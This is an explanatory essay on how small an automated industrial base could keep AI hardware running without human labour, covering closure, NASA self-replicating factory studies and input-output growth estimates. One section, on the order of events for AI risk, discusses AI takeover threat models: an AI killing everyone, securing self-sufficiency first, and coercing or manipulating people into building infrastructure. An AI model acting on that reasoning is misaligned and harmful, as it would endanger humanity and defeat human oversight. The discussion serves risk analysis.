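# The smallest industrial base that could keep AI compute running without people

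## What it would mean for AI compute to sustain itself

AI systems run on chips, and the chips need electricity, cooling and a building. People mine the metals, keep the chip factories working, pour the concrete, string the power lines and replace the parts that fail. An AI would be self-sufficient if its machines did all of this without human labour. Its industrial base would be every mine, plant, tool, robot and power source that its hardware depends on. No such base exists, and it is unclear how large one would have to be. It might have to include nearly all of modern industry, or only a much shorter list of machines.

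The term comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed it in January as a more useful milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people had begun to apply to systems already on sale. The definition covers a population of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after the sudden death of every human.

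The sudden death of everyone is a test meant to rule out human help that nobody had noticed. It makes the definition depend on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI that could run power stations through robots would probably fail the test if people still ran the stations and few of the robots existed. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate the chain quickly once AI can handle it, but she concedes that there may be a period when nobody can tell how replaceable the last few human workers are.

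### Running, replacing and growing

Arguments about whether AI "needs" people often run together three conditions that differ a great deal in difficulty.

Running means that existing equipment keeps working for a while after people stop tending it, which requires no factories. How long it lasts depends on the power source and on luck with breakdowns. A solar panel can work for decades, but a power station that burns fuel stops when deliveries stop.

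Replacing means making a new part for each one that wears out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, puts the life of a GPU (the usual kind of AI accelerator) at about five to seven years. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) assumes one to three years for hard-driven data-centre GPUs. Its evidence is mixed. It includes an often-repeated remark by an anonymous Google engineer, but also a study of 18,688 GPUs in which the typical time to a serious failure was about 2.8 years. GPUs would last longer with gentler use. Even so, a fleet of a million accelerators needs 200,000 new ones a year to stay the same size if each lasts five years, and 500,000 if each lasts two. The machines that make the accelerators wear out too, and so do the machines that make those machines.

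Growing means producing more than wears out. Cotra points out that an AI population could at first grow by software alone, using smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those savings eventually run out, and then more copies need more mines, fabs, buildings and power. Robots matter here because they do the work and are also one of its products. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, full automation of physical work means that robots can do every economic task, including making more robots.

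Cotra's definition requires growth and, over a long enough period, new materials and energy sources as the old ones run out. But the need to replace parts determines how large the industrial base must be, because a base that can remake all its parts can also grow, given raw materials and some spare capacity. If it cannot remake one essential part, it will stop when the last spare is gone, however fast it was growing before.

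### One accelerator, from ore to electricity

Nvidia's A100 accelerator, released in 2020, is a convenient example because Falk and colleagues had one taken apart, ground up and analysed. They found 32 elements. The card contained about 1.37 kilograms of copper, nearly all of it in the heatsink, the metal block that carries heat away. The next most abundant elements were iron (45 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11). The rest were present in smaller amounts, down to hundredths of a gram of gold. Most of the silicon was in the circuit board, and the chip and its memory held less than four grams of it.

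The metals begin as ore. People drill and blast the rock, drive or supervise the trucks, repair the crushers and watch over the smelters. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* describes some of these workers: equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, indebted miners digging cobalt out of the hills around Kolwezi in Congo, and rural migrants in the aluminium smelters of Yunnan and West Kalimantan.

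Furnace crews heat quartz with carbon to make crude silicon, which chemical plants then purify to an extreme degree. Workers at a crystal-growing plant melt the purified silicon in a crucible made of unusually pure quartz and draw out a single cylindrical crystal. According to a course text from the University of Illinois, one crystal is often 30 centimetres across and a metre or more long. The plant saws the crystal into thin discs called wafers, then polishes and inspects them.

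In the fab, a machine then coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and shines a pattern onto it. A wash removes the film where the light has weakened it, and a chemical treatment alters only the bare silicon. The fab strips off the remaining film and repeats the process with other patterns until the wafer carries complete transistors and wiring. Machines now do nearly all of the handling, but people design the chip, install and service the tools, and work out why a batch has gone wrong. The fab also uses up materials such as neon, fluorine compounds and large volumes of ultra-pure water. These don't show up in a chemical analysis of the finished accelerator, so a list of 32 elements understates what the loop has to supply.

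Packaging workers oversee the machines that cut the wafer into chips, mount each chip beside its memory on a small layered board, wire the two together and test them. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online atlas of the supply chain, traces the board's insulating film to Brazilian sugarcane.

At the server factory, assemblers mount the accelerators on larger boards and add processors, power supplies and a metal case. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which covers one such board for a later accelerator, includes the transport of materials as a separate stage, so the loop must include drivers, ship's crews and dockworkers. NVIDIA's accounting ends at the factory gate, but the loop also includes the construction crews who build the data centre, the electricians and pipefitters who install its power and cooling, and the technicians who replace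 what fails. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) places millions of GPUs in a few thousand data centres worldwide.

The last part of the chain is the power supply, which includes generating plants, transformers and lines, as well as control-room operators and outdoor repair crews. The chain is circular, because the power station contains copper, steel and control chips, while the copper mine needs electricity and uses trucks that contain chips.

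Globaia divides the chain into 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them, spread over 15 countries. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Each stage covers many plants and many kinds of work, so machines would have to learn far more than 109 separate tasks.

### A workshop that lacks only ball bearings

Engineers who study self-reproducing machinery have a few terms for this, which an imaginary workshop can illustrate. The workshop has a furnace, a lathe, a milling machine and some robot arms. Given scrap steel and electricity, it can make every part of its machines except the ball bearings, which are delivered from outside.

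Closure is the degree to which a productive system can make everything it consists of. If this workshop's machines contain 1,000 parts and it can make all but the 20 bearings, its closure is 98 per cent by number of parts. Measuring by weight or cost would give a different figure. The bearings are its vitamins, the small share it must still import, just as a body needs small amounts of nutrients it cannot make. If the workshop learned to make bearings, and the tools for making them, it would have full closure and become a closed loop. Until then, the 98 per cent is a poor guide to how long it would survive alone, because it can run only as long as its bearings last.

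A seed factory is a starting set of machines meant to grow into a larger or more complete set. Here the seed might be the furnace, the lathe and one robot arm, which then build the milling machine and the other arms. A seed can be much smaller than a closed loop, as long as somebody keeps sending the vitamins while it grows.

Doubling time is how long a system needs to produce a second set of all its equipment while keeping the first set in repair. If the workshop could build a second set in ten months using all of its effort, but spends a fifth of that effort on repairs, its doubling time is twelve and a half months. If repairs take all of its effort, it can maintain itself but never doubles.

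### Why the order of events matters for AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, suggested in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would also be killing itself. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. GPUs wear out, and the supply chain that replaces them is among the most complicated ever built. Much of the knowledge needed to run it exists only in engineers' heads.

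AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to do these jobs, but thinks it would be risking its survival on skills it had never tried. Robots as dexterous as people would reduce that risk but not remove it, since people themselves take years to learn a trade. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would find it easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than one lying about its aims. It could also persuade or coerce the people who have the skills, though there are many of them, spread across many countries. All of this assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so a reason to survive. AI Impacts accepts the assumption for the sake of argument, and adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone.

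On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), several readers were unconvinced. One observed that an AI able to kill everybody at once would surely have secured its independence beforehand. Others suggested that it might find a far simpler way to make its hardware, or keep some people alive to work. These are fair points against the idea that dependence makes humanity safe. They are weaker against the narrower claim that a competent AI with long-term goals would first become able to sustain itself, and only then be free to do without people. That claim does not cover an incompetent AI, and one reader imagined a system that wrecks civilisation without thinking ahead and later needs maintenance that nobody is left to do.

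Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and his team identified a similar condition when they studied how AI could cause human extinction. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports that they listed four things the AI would need, including the ability to keep operating without people to support it. The team was thinking more about how the AI could kill everyone than about its long-term survival. Scattered survivors would outlast the collapse of society, and the AI would have to keep working after the collapse to reach them.

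Cotra agrees that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out the last person, but adds that they might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They could also manipulate or force people into building the infrastructure they lack. A far-sighted AI would therefore need a closed loop before causing human extinction, but the closed loop is a poor warning sign for loss of control, which could come earlier.

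How much earlier depends partly on how many people the AI would still need. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a halfway case in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Cotra argues that if a thousand such workers were enough, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the AI going. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because so many of the remaining jobs are tied to a place. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the 1 per cent of the work that the robot cannot.

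### Where things stand in late 2026

AI now does a large amount of cognitive work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI systems had begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

People still do most of the physical work. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to build a "lights-out" car plant in Michigan that would run without people, but the robots could not tell one car model from another, and the company eventually closed it. Most factories are still far from running without people. Manufacturers have been producing humanoid robots by the thousand, but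 Cotra estimates that they are not yet very useful.

In a later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that removing the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 per cent, as it always would have. Tractors multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would sit idle without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could produce anything in a sector, however slowly, and judges AI research to be very near it. AI production, which includes the whole stack of chips, fabs, tool makers and power plants, is further off. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median guess is fifty.

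Neither Cotra nor Lee could say how many people the present AI population depends on. Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute it. A proper count would require a map of the whole stack showing which tasks are done by people and which by machines. Cotra described making that map as a project someone could take up.

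## How closure is defined and measured

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes two earlier objections to the idea. The first was that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, as when an assembly line makes cars that could never make an assembly line, however many there were. The second was an apparent paradox in which a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. Since that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

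Von Neumann's design has four parts, which Freitas and Merkle label with letters in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Constructor A builds any machine whose blueprints it receives, copier B duplicates blueprints, and controller C operates the other two. The fourth part is a set of blueprints for A, B and C. The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprints, then has the constructor read them, build a second A, B and C, and attach the duplicate. The blueprints don't have to describe themselves, because the machine both follows them as instructions and copies them without interpreting them. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. If the blueprints also describe another device, D, the copy will include D even though its parent had none, so a machine can make something more complex than itself.

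Von Neumann proved that self-reproduction is logically possible in an abstract grid of cells that each take one of 29 states and respond to their neighbours. His constructor could build any pattern of inactive cells, which is far more than copying requires. Pesavento (1995) notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that Langton later showed a machine can reproduce without being such a universal constructor.

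The proof assumes that the parts are already available. In von Neumann's informal and more physical version, the machine moves about in a sea of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against its instructions, and either attaches it or throws it back. Supplying better parts makes replication easier. NASA's team imagined a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, gives the general rule that the more of the work the surroundings do, the simpler the machine can be. A closure figure therefore means little without a statement of what comes from outside. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed a machine that would start from air, seawater and sand instead of ready-made parts. A self-sufficient industrial base would also have to start from raw materials.

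### Matter, energy and information

The NASA study, from a 1980 summer workshop, examined a lunar factory that would copy itself. The team split closure into three requirements. A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power to do this, in the right form. It has information closure if it can direct and control every step. The system still takes in sunlight and ore, since thermodynamics would rule out sealing it off, but it gathers them itself.

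Information closure covers human operators, so a factory that depends on controllers on Earth has only partial information closure, however many of its own parts it makes. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) deliberately proposes a factory of this kind. It would make almost all its parts from local material, and astronauts or remote operators would run it.

Removing the operators can create a gap in closure elsewhere. William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, encountered this problem in 1980 when he asked whether a machine shop could replicate itself. Freitas and Merkle reproduce much of his report. Bradley had visited a machinery manufacturer in Muncy, Pennsylvania, whose toolmaking shop maintained the company's lathes, milling machines and presses. He proposed taking every machine apart, listing its parts, and checking whether the shop could make them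 all. He concluded that a well-equipped shop could pass this test if it had skilled machinists, although it would still need power, abrasives and steel stock from outside.

Bradley then considered replacing the machinists with mobile, computer-controlled manipulators. The shop could make most of a manipulator but not its chips, so it came close to making all its own parts only while people ran it. Automating the labour adds the robots, and everything that goes into them, to what the loop must make.

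### A parts list that has to end

NASA's team assessed closure by asking whether the system can make every part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The team asked this about eleven functions, including mining, machining, transport, inspection, storage, repair and computing.

If the imaginary workshop that lacked only ball bearings gets a grinder that can make them, it passes the first test. But it can still fail on speed. If its machines hold 20 bearings and each bearing lasts two years, the workshop needs ten new ones a year, and a grinder that makes only eight is too slow. One of NASA's remedies for slowness was to allow more time. That works for a factory that only has to finish one copy of itself, but not for one whose existing machines are wearing out in the meantime.

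The grinder also has parts that the workshop may not be able to make. Adding a machine to make one missing part can therefore leave the workshop missing others, and whether this ever stops depends on how many new kinds of part each addition requires. Let r be the average number of kinds of part, not already on the list, needed to make one kind of part. A workshop with 1,000 kinds of part then needs 1,000r more, which in turn require another 1,000r², and so on.

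If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. If r is below 1, the total is 1,000/(1 − r) kinds of part, which is 10,000 at r = 0.9 and 100,000 at r = 0.99. When r is close to 1, a small error in r therefore causes a large error in the estimated size of the loop.

In a real industry, r would fall as the list grew, because later machines reuse the same bolts, motors and wire. NASA's study repeats an argument by two engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, that the list must end. Taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of kinds of part. Fewer operations make those parts, because one operation can make several kinds, and still fewer machines perform the operations. The argument is sound, but it guarantees only that the list would end by the time it covered all of present industry.

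Freitas and Merkle quote a similar existence proof by Friedman, that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories. Some critics have replied that these factories depend on people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system which makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. That may be adequate as a definition of replication, but self-sufficient AI also needs machines to supply the labour, and no existing economy proves that this is possible. NASA's study, which Freitas had co-edited, left open the main question of how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

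The condition on r counts kinds of parts but ignores quantities. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of space settlements, gives a version that includes quantities. Each entry of a matrix A is the amount of one product that the system uses up in making one unit of another. The vector x lists the amounts the system makes, and d lists the amounts it must have left over, including replacement equipment. The system produces enough if x − Ax is at least d for every product.

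If steel were the only product and making a tonne of it used up 0.2 tonnes, the works would have to make 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 tonnes to have one tonne left. With many products, the spectral radius of A replaces the 0.2. In the long run, each round of supplying inputs multiplies the demand for further inputs by this factor, so it must be below 1. (A related calculation gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.) Turyshev warns that passing the spectral radius test does not show that the processes exist. Filling in the matrix already assumes a way of making each product.

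### Kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine

For raw materials, NASA's team went beyond definitions and calculated some numbers. They used an extraction ratio, R, which is the mass of soil a factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the factory recovers from the soil. Suppose a machine is mostly iron and aluminium, with some silicon and a little copper. The table uses NASA's average figures for soil from the lunar maria (the Moon's dark plains) and NASA's assumption that E is 0.93 for every element.

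| Element | Share of machine (O) | Share of soil (I) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 60% | 13.2% | 4.9 |
| Aluminium | 20% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| Silicon | 19% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| Copper | 1% | 14.4 parts per million | 747 |

The factory can extract the elements one after another from the same soil, so the R of the whole machine is the highest figure in the column, not the sum. It has to dig about 750 kilograms of soil to make one kilogram of machine, nearly all of it to get ten grams of copper.

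The team did this calculation for three compositions. The first contained 84 elements, in the proportions of American material consumption in the 1970s, and reached full closure at R = 2,984. The second was "demandite", a 28-element average of the non-fuel minerals that Americans used in 1968, which reached full closure at R = 1,631. The third was the team's own factory design, which used only 18 elements and reached full closure at R = 45. Avoiding scarce elements could therefore cut the amount of digging by a factor of more than 60.

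All three passed 90 per cent closure much earlier, at R between 2 and 14. The last 10 per cent required ten to a thousand times as much soil. NASA concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest as vitamins, or to design the factory around what the local soil contains.

The shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact figures. For simplicity, the team applied a 93 per cent recovery rate to every element, which is generous for those present at a few parts per million. Lunar ratios also don't apply to Earth, where ore deposits concentrate copper and other scarce metals. A larger limitation is that the curve covers only chemical elements, so a factory with all 18 would score 100 per cent even if it could not make parts such as ball bearings.

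### What a percentage leaves out

NASA's closure score adds up the elements by mass. An element counts in full if the factory processes enough soil to supply it, and otherwise in proportion to the share supplied. At R = 14, the machine in the table gets all its iron, aluminium and silicon, which make up 99 per cent of its mass, but just under 2 per cent (14/747) of its copper. Its score is therefore about 99 per cent, although it lacks nearly all the copper it needs to wind its motors.

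The study also gives the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate itself. A closed loop has a ratio of zero. The example machine's ratio would be about 1 per cent, which is just as misleading because it is also based on mass. AI hardware has the same problem: most of the metal in the A100 that Falk and colleagues took apart was in its heatsink, so a plant that could make only heatsinks would score very well by mass.

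Measuring closure by mass also leaves out the equipment needed to make the missing parts. Friedman noted that it takes many tons of machinery to make a few ounces of microchips, and Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to one. Designers of lunar factories therefore nearly always count chips among the vitamins, the parts that must be imported. A factory that makes its own chips may be much larger than one that imports them. For this reason, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) treats nearly full closure as vastly easier than full closure.

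The closure figure depends on what is counted. An automated plant might build a 100-kilogram robot from 500 parts, making all of them except 50 chips, sensors and other small components that together weigh one kilogram. Closure is then 99 per cent by mass and 90 per cent by number of parts. If the robot costs $20,000 and the bought-in parts account for $8,000 of that, closure by value is 60 per cent. If the robot and its components take 200 hours of work in total, and people do 140 of those hours, mostly making the chips and repairing the plant, closure by labour is 30 per cent.

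The figures differ because each measure weights components differently. Measuring by mass gives the most weight to heavy parts such as frames and castings. Counting parts gives a bolt the same weight as a processor, and the result depends on whether a bought-in circuit board counts as one part or several hundred. Price reflects some of the work and equipment behind a component, but also wages, patents and scarcity, all of which might change if machines did the work. Labour is closest to Cotra's definition, which allows no human work. Even 99.9 per cent closure by labour would not be enough if the remaining human task were restarting a furnace that shuts down once a month.

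How much the missing share matters also depends on what the system is for. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes a factory design with 80 per cent closure, in which a fifth of the mass of each new factory would come from Earth. If a factory weighs 100 tonnes, each copy needs 20 tonnes of imports, and the 1,023 copies produced by ten doublings need more than 20,000 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues found that chips alone would become too expensive to send to the Moon within a few decades of such growth.

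An industrial base without people could use only the vitamins (parts and materials it cannot make itself) already in store, because there would be nobody to make more. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes a system with the same limit. Its machines would consist of 95 to 99 per cent local material, and a single probe would bring enough vitamins for 3,000 of them. The paper calls this 100 per cent closure until the vitamins run out, but the system would still depend on a finite stockpile.

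Because a small missing share can stop the whole system, Turyshev proposes judging independence separately for each essential class of product. Where the system cannot yet make enough of a product, the useful figure is how long its stock will last, which is the usable reserve divided by the yearly shortfall. If the workshop has 60 spare bearings, needs ten a year and makes none, the bearings will last six years. If the grinder makes eight a year, they will last thirty. The system can run only until the first essential item runs out.

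Turyshev would also count outside expertise, software checks, calibration standards and hidden stores as imports if the system cannot run without them. If the workshop made all its own parts but sent its gauges to a laboratory each year for calibration, it would still depend on the laboratory.

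## How much of today's economy the loop needs

Applying Turyshev's test to a whole industrial base requires knowing how much of every product goes into every other. Nobody has that information for a base that runs without people, but governments publish a coarse version for today's economies in input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product.

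The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then spends years turning the answers into tables, so the most recent set covers 2017.

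### An economy of machines and electricity

Suppose an economy has only two products, machines and electricity. Each machine can work either as a builder, which makes one new machine a year and uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, or as a generator, which produces 40 MWh a year. A tenth of the machines wear out every year. With 80 builders and 20 generators, the table for one year looks like this:

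| Product | Used by builders | Used by generators | Added to the stock | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 8 | 2 | 70 | 80 |
| Electricity (MWh) | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |

The ten machines in the first two columns replace those that wore out. The other 70 add to a stock of 100, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2/0.7 years, or almost exactly one year.

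Any other mix would grow more slowly. With 50 builders and 50 generators, three-quarters of the electricity would go to waste and the economy would make only 50 machines. With 90 builders and 10 generators, only 40 of the builders would have electricity. The highest possible growth rate, here 0.7, is called the von Neumann growth rate. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find it for any number of products.

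With two products, we can calculate the growth rate more simply. Making one machine a year takes one builder and a quarter of a generator, or 1.25 machines. Each machine in the stock therefore yields 1/1.25 = 0.8 new machines a year, and subtracting wear of 0.1 leaves a growth rate of 0.7 a year. So the growth rate depends on how much equipment a year's output requires and how fast that equipment wears out.

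With many products, the same accounts take this form:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

As in Turyshev's test, x is what the economy makes and A is what it uses up in making it, such as the builders' electricity. Per unit of yearly output, D is the equipment each industry must replace every year, and B is the equipment it must have in place. The growth rate is g. A year's output has to cover running needs, replacing worn-out equipment, and adding to the stock of equipment.

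Rearranging gives (I − A − D)x = gBx, where I is the identity matrix, so Ix is just x. The left side is what remains of each product after running needs and wear. The right side is the equipment needed to enlarge every industry by the fraction g. Finding a mix of industries, x, for which the two sides match is called a generalised eigenvalue problem. If every industry depends on every other, directly or indirectly, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one such mix contains a positive amount of every product. Its g is the fastest growth rate that the whole economy can sustain.

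The equation doesn't depend on the size of the economy. Ten machines in the same mix would also grow at 0.7, and in theory so would a thousandth of a machine. An input-output table can therefore give the growth rate and proportions of a closed loop, but not its minimum size.

### Doubling in about a year

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, fills in these matrices for the United States. Binder took A from the 2017 tables, using 398 sectors. For B, Binder used official figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns, about $27 trillion in all, and added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities. D came from official rates of wear, typically 10 to 20 per cent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for structures.

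Binder then added two sectors to replace the workers. The first makes robot bodies for about $30,000 each, from a blend of the inputs that now go into machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. Each body works almost round the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. The second sector runs data centres. A server with eight accelerators, together with its share of the building, power and cooling, costs $425,000 and supplies the AI needed to replace about 130 workers. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its present labour costs, and robots in proportion to the part of those costs that pays for physical work.

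The resulting doubling times, in years, assume that the economy reinvests all its output:

| How hard existing plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | At ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full output on existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Round the clock, with realistic stoppages | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of every week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

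Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. Accounting for costlier mining and energy, and for construction lags, raises the central figure in the third row from 0.88 to about 1.2 years.

In a later article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in the table it nearly doubles the doubling time. Still, an economy that doubles every two years would be growing far faster than any today. The cost of computing is also very uncertain. The figure of 130 workers per server relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

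Construction, machinery, primary metals, vehicles, fabricated metal products and electronics would together rise from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Construction would rise from 4.7 per cent to 19.5 per cent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. These shares use today's prices, which would shift as the economy changed, so Binder advises against taking them too literally.

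Consumer goods and most services almost disappear. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the jobs people usually mention in debates about automation, such as waiter, doctor, babysitter, teacher and lawyer, are unnecessary if the aim is only to build more machines. Research is also unnecessary once the designs exist.

So a closed loop could leave out most of what today's economy spends money on, but it may still need more than the six large industries. Nothing in Binder's fastest-growing economy goes to consumers, so the remaining third or so of its output must be used by other industries.

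### Offices, lunches and the methods of 1947

The calculation so far keeps each industry's purchases as they were in 2017. If a mining company buys lunch for its workers, lunch counts as an input to ore. Later in the series, Binder goes through the tables row by row and removes the inputs that are there only because the industries employ people.

The largest saving comes from offices and other commercial buildings, whether a company owns or rents them. The second largest comes from the management and administrative services that coordinate human staff, including payroll and personnel departments. Factories keep their buildings but no longer need toilets, locker rooms or car parks, and trucks no longer need cabs. Binder applies a flat cut of 10 per cent to these. Legal and accounting services shrink but don't disappear, since an automated company would still have to audit its books and decide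 where to invest.

If construction lags are as short as Binder considers realistic, these cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, shortening the doubling time from about twelve months to nine and a half. Binder is more confident in this adjustment than in those that follow. It probably shortens the list of things the loop must make by less than it cuts spending, because an economy without offices still needs steel, glass, wiring and cranes for its factories.

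Growth would also be faster with older production methods. Since 1947, American industry has mostly advanced by replacing workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of equipment needed per unit of output, which the von Neumann growth rate depends on. Binder finds that the growth rate calculated with free labour has more than halved over seventy years. A 1947 steel mill might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but if robots make labour cheap, the older mill is the better choice because it needs less machinery per tonne.

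In the two-product economy, for example, suppose an older kind of workshop makes one machine a year with half as much equipment but several more workers, and the robots replacing those extra workers amount to a tenth of a machine. The equipment needed to make one machine a year, including the generator, then falls from 1.25 to 0.85, and the growth rate rises from 0.7 to 1/0.85 − 0.1, or about 1.08.

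The economy of 1947 had no way to make a robot or a GPU, so Binder models the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each using the methods of its own year. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers and ships them to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, and an optimisation program picks the cheapest source for each. Other inputs have to come from the same island, so a 1972 smelter uses 1972 construction and 1972 law firms.

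Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods similar enough to compare across the years. The program mostly takes heavy industrial goods from the oldest islands and machinery from 1987. In the most cautious version, the islands trade only goods that Binder could compare in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. With the human-presence cuts included, it grows at 1.12 a year and doubles in about seven and a half months. The doubling time falls below five months if the islands also trade more goods, run every plant more like the best ones and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. These faster versions rest on weaker evidence, including comparisons of inflation-adjusted sales and rough engineering guesses about how much cheaper equipment could be. Binder's central range is four to eight months.

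The older methods show that, with plenty of robots, the loop could use simpler equipment than present-day factories do, which could make the loop smaller. But all five islands depend on robots and chips from 2017, so the older methods don't simplify the most complicated part of the supply chain.

### Simpler models and slower forecasts

Binder describes the one-year doubling as in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including Forethought's in *The Industrial Explosion* and a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). The review supports the mechanism more than the one-year figure.

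In their simplest case of self-reproducing machines, the stock of capital, K, grows by sAK − dK a year. A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that is reinvested, and d is the rate of wear. The economy of builders and generators fits this formula, with A = 0.8, s = 1 and d = 0.1. Binder's tables provide, in effect, a measurement of A from real industries.

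Trammell and Korinek also include a fixed input, which they call land, to represent natural resources. They find that if land accounts for 5 per cent of output, automation raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. By their formula, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would speed up to about 27 per cent and double roughly every two and a half years. Without continuing technological progress, however, the fixed supply of land would eventually bring growth to a halt. Binder's main calculation has no such limit, so its steady growth applies only while ore and energy are plentiful.

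Jones and Tonetti forecast a much slower acceleration. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Even when machines do most of them, the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", limit total output.

The disagreement is largely about whether automation will be complete. Binder answers that a few tasks that still need people would matter less than they seem to, because workers could move into them from all the other jobs. If one task in twenty still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a reasonable reply for an economy with people in it, but it doesn't help with self-sufficient AI because there would be no workers to move.

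### One missing chemical

Products can be weak links too, and an input-output table shows only some of them. The equation fixes the inputs each sector needs per unit of output, so every sector is essential to the sectors that buy from it. An economy with no electricity, for example, produces nothing, however many machines it has. But products within a sector are measured in dollars and treated as interchangeable, so the table doesn't show when one of them is essential.

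The 2017 table puts iron, gold and silver ore in the same sector, for instance, so the calculation would not change if mines stopped producing gold and produced extra iron of equal value. The same is true of chemicals. A fab cannot print a circuit without the light-sensitive film that coats the wafer, but the film is a tiny part of what the chemical industry sells. If the film vanished and paint sales rose to match, chip production would stop, but the table and the computed growth rate would stay the same.

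Binder groups products into 398 sectors because tracking each of the millions of different products that industry makes each year is impractical. Even one million products would average about 2,500 per sector. The equipment figures are coarser still. Official statistics divide equipment among only about 70 industries, so each sector takes the ratio of equipment to output of the larger industry it belongs to. A chip plant therefore gets the same ratio as electronics manufacturing in general, although chip plants are unusually expensive.

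For AI, this matters most with chips. A reader of the first post suggested that chip production might limit growth. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment required and that the industry could expand to compensate for long lead times. But Binder had not investigated the question in detail, and conceded that the calculation might miss a chip bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

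A product can be essential even if it makes up a small share of spending or mass. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so higher mining costs do little to slow Binder's economy, but without any mining that economy would run out of metal.

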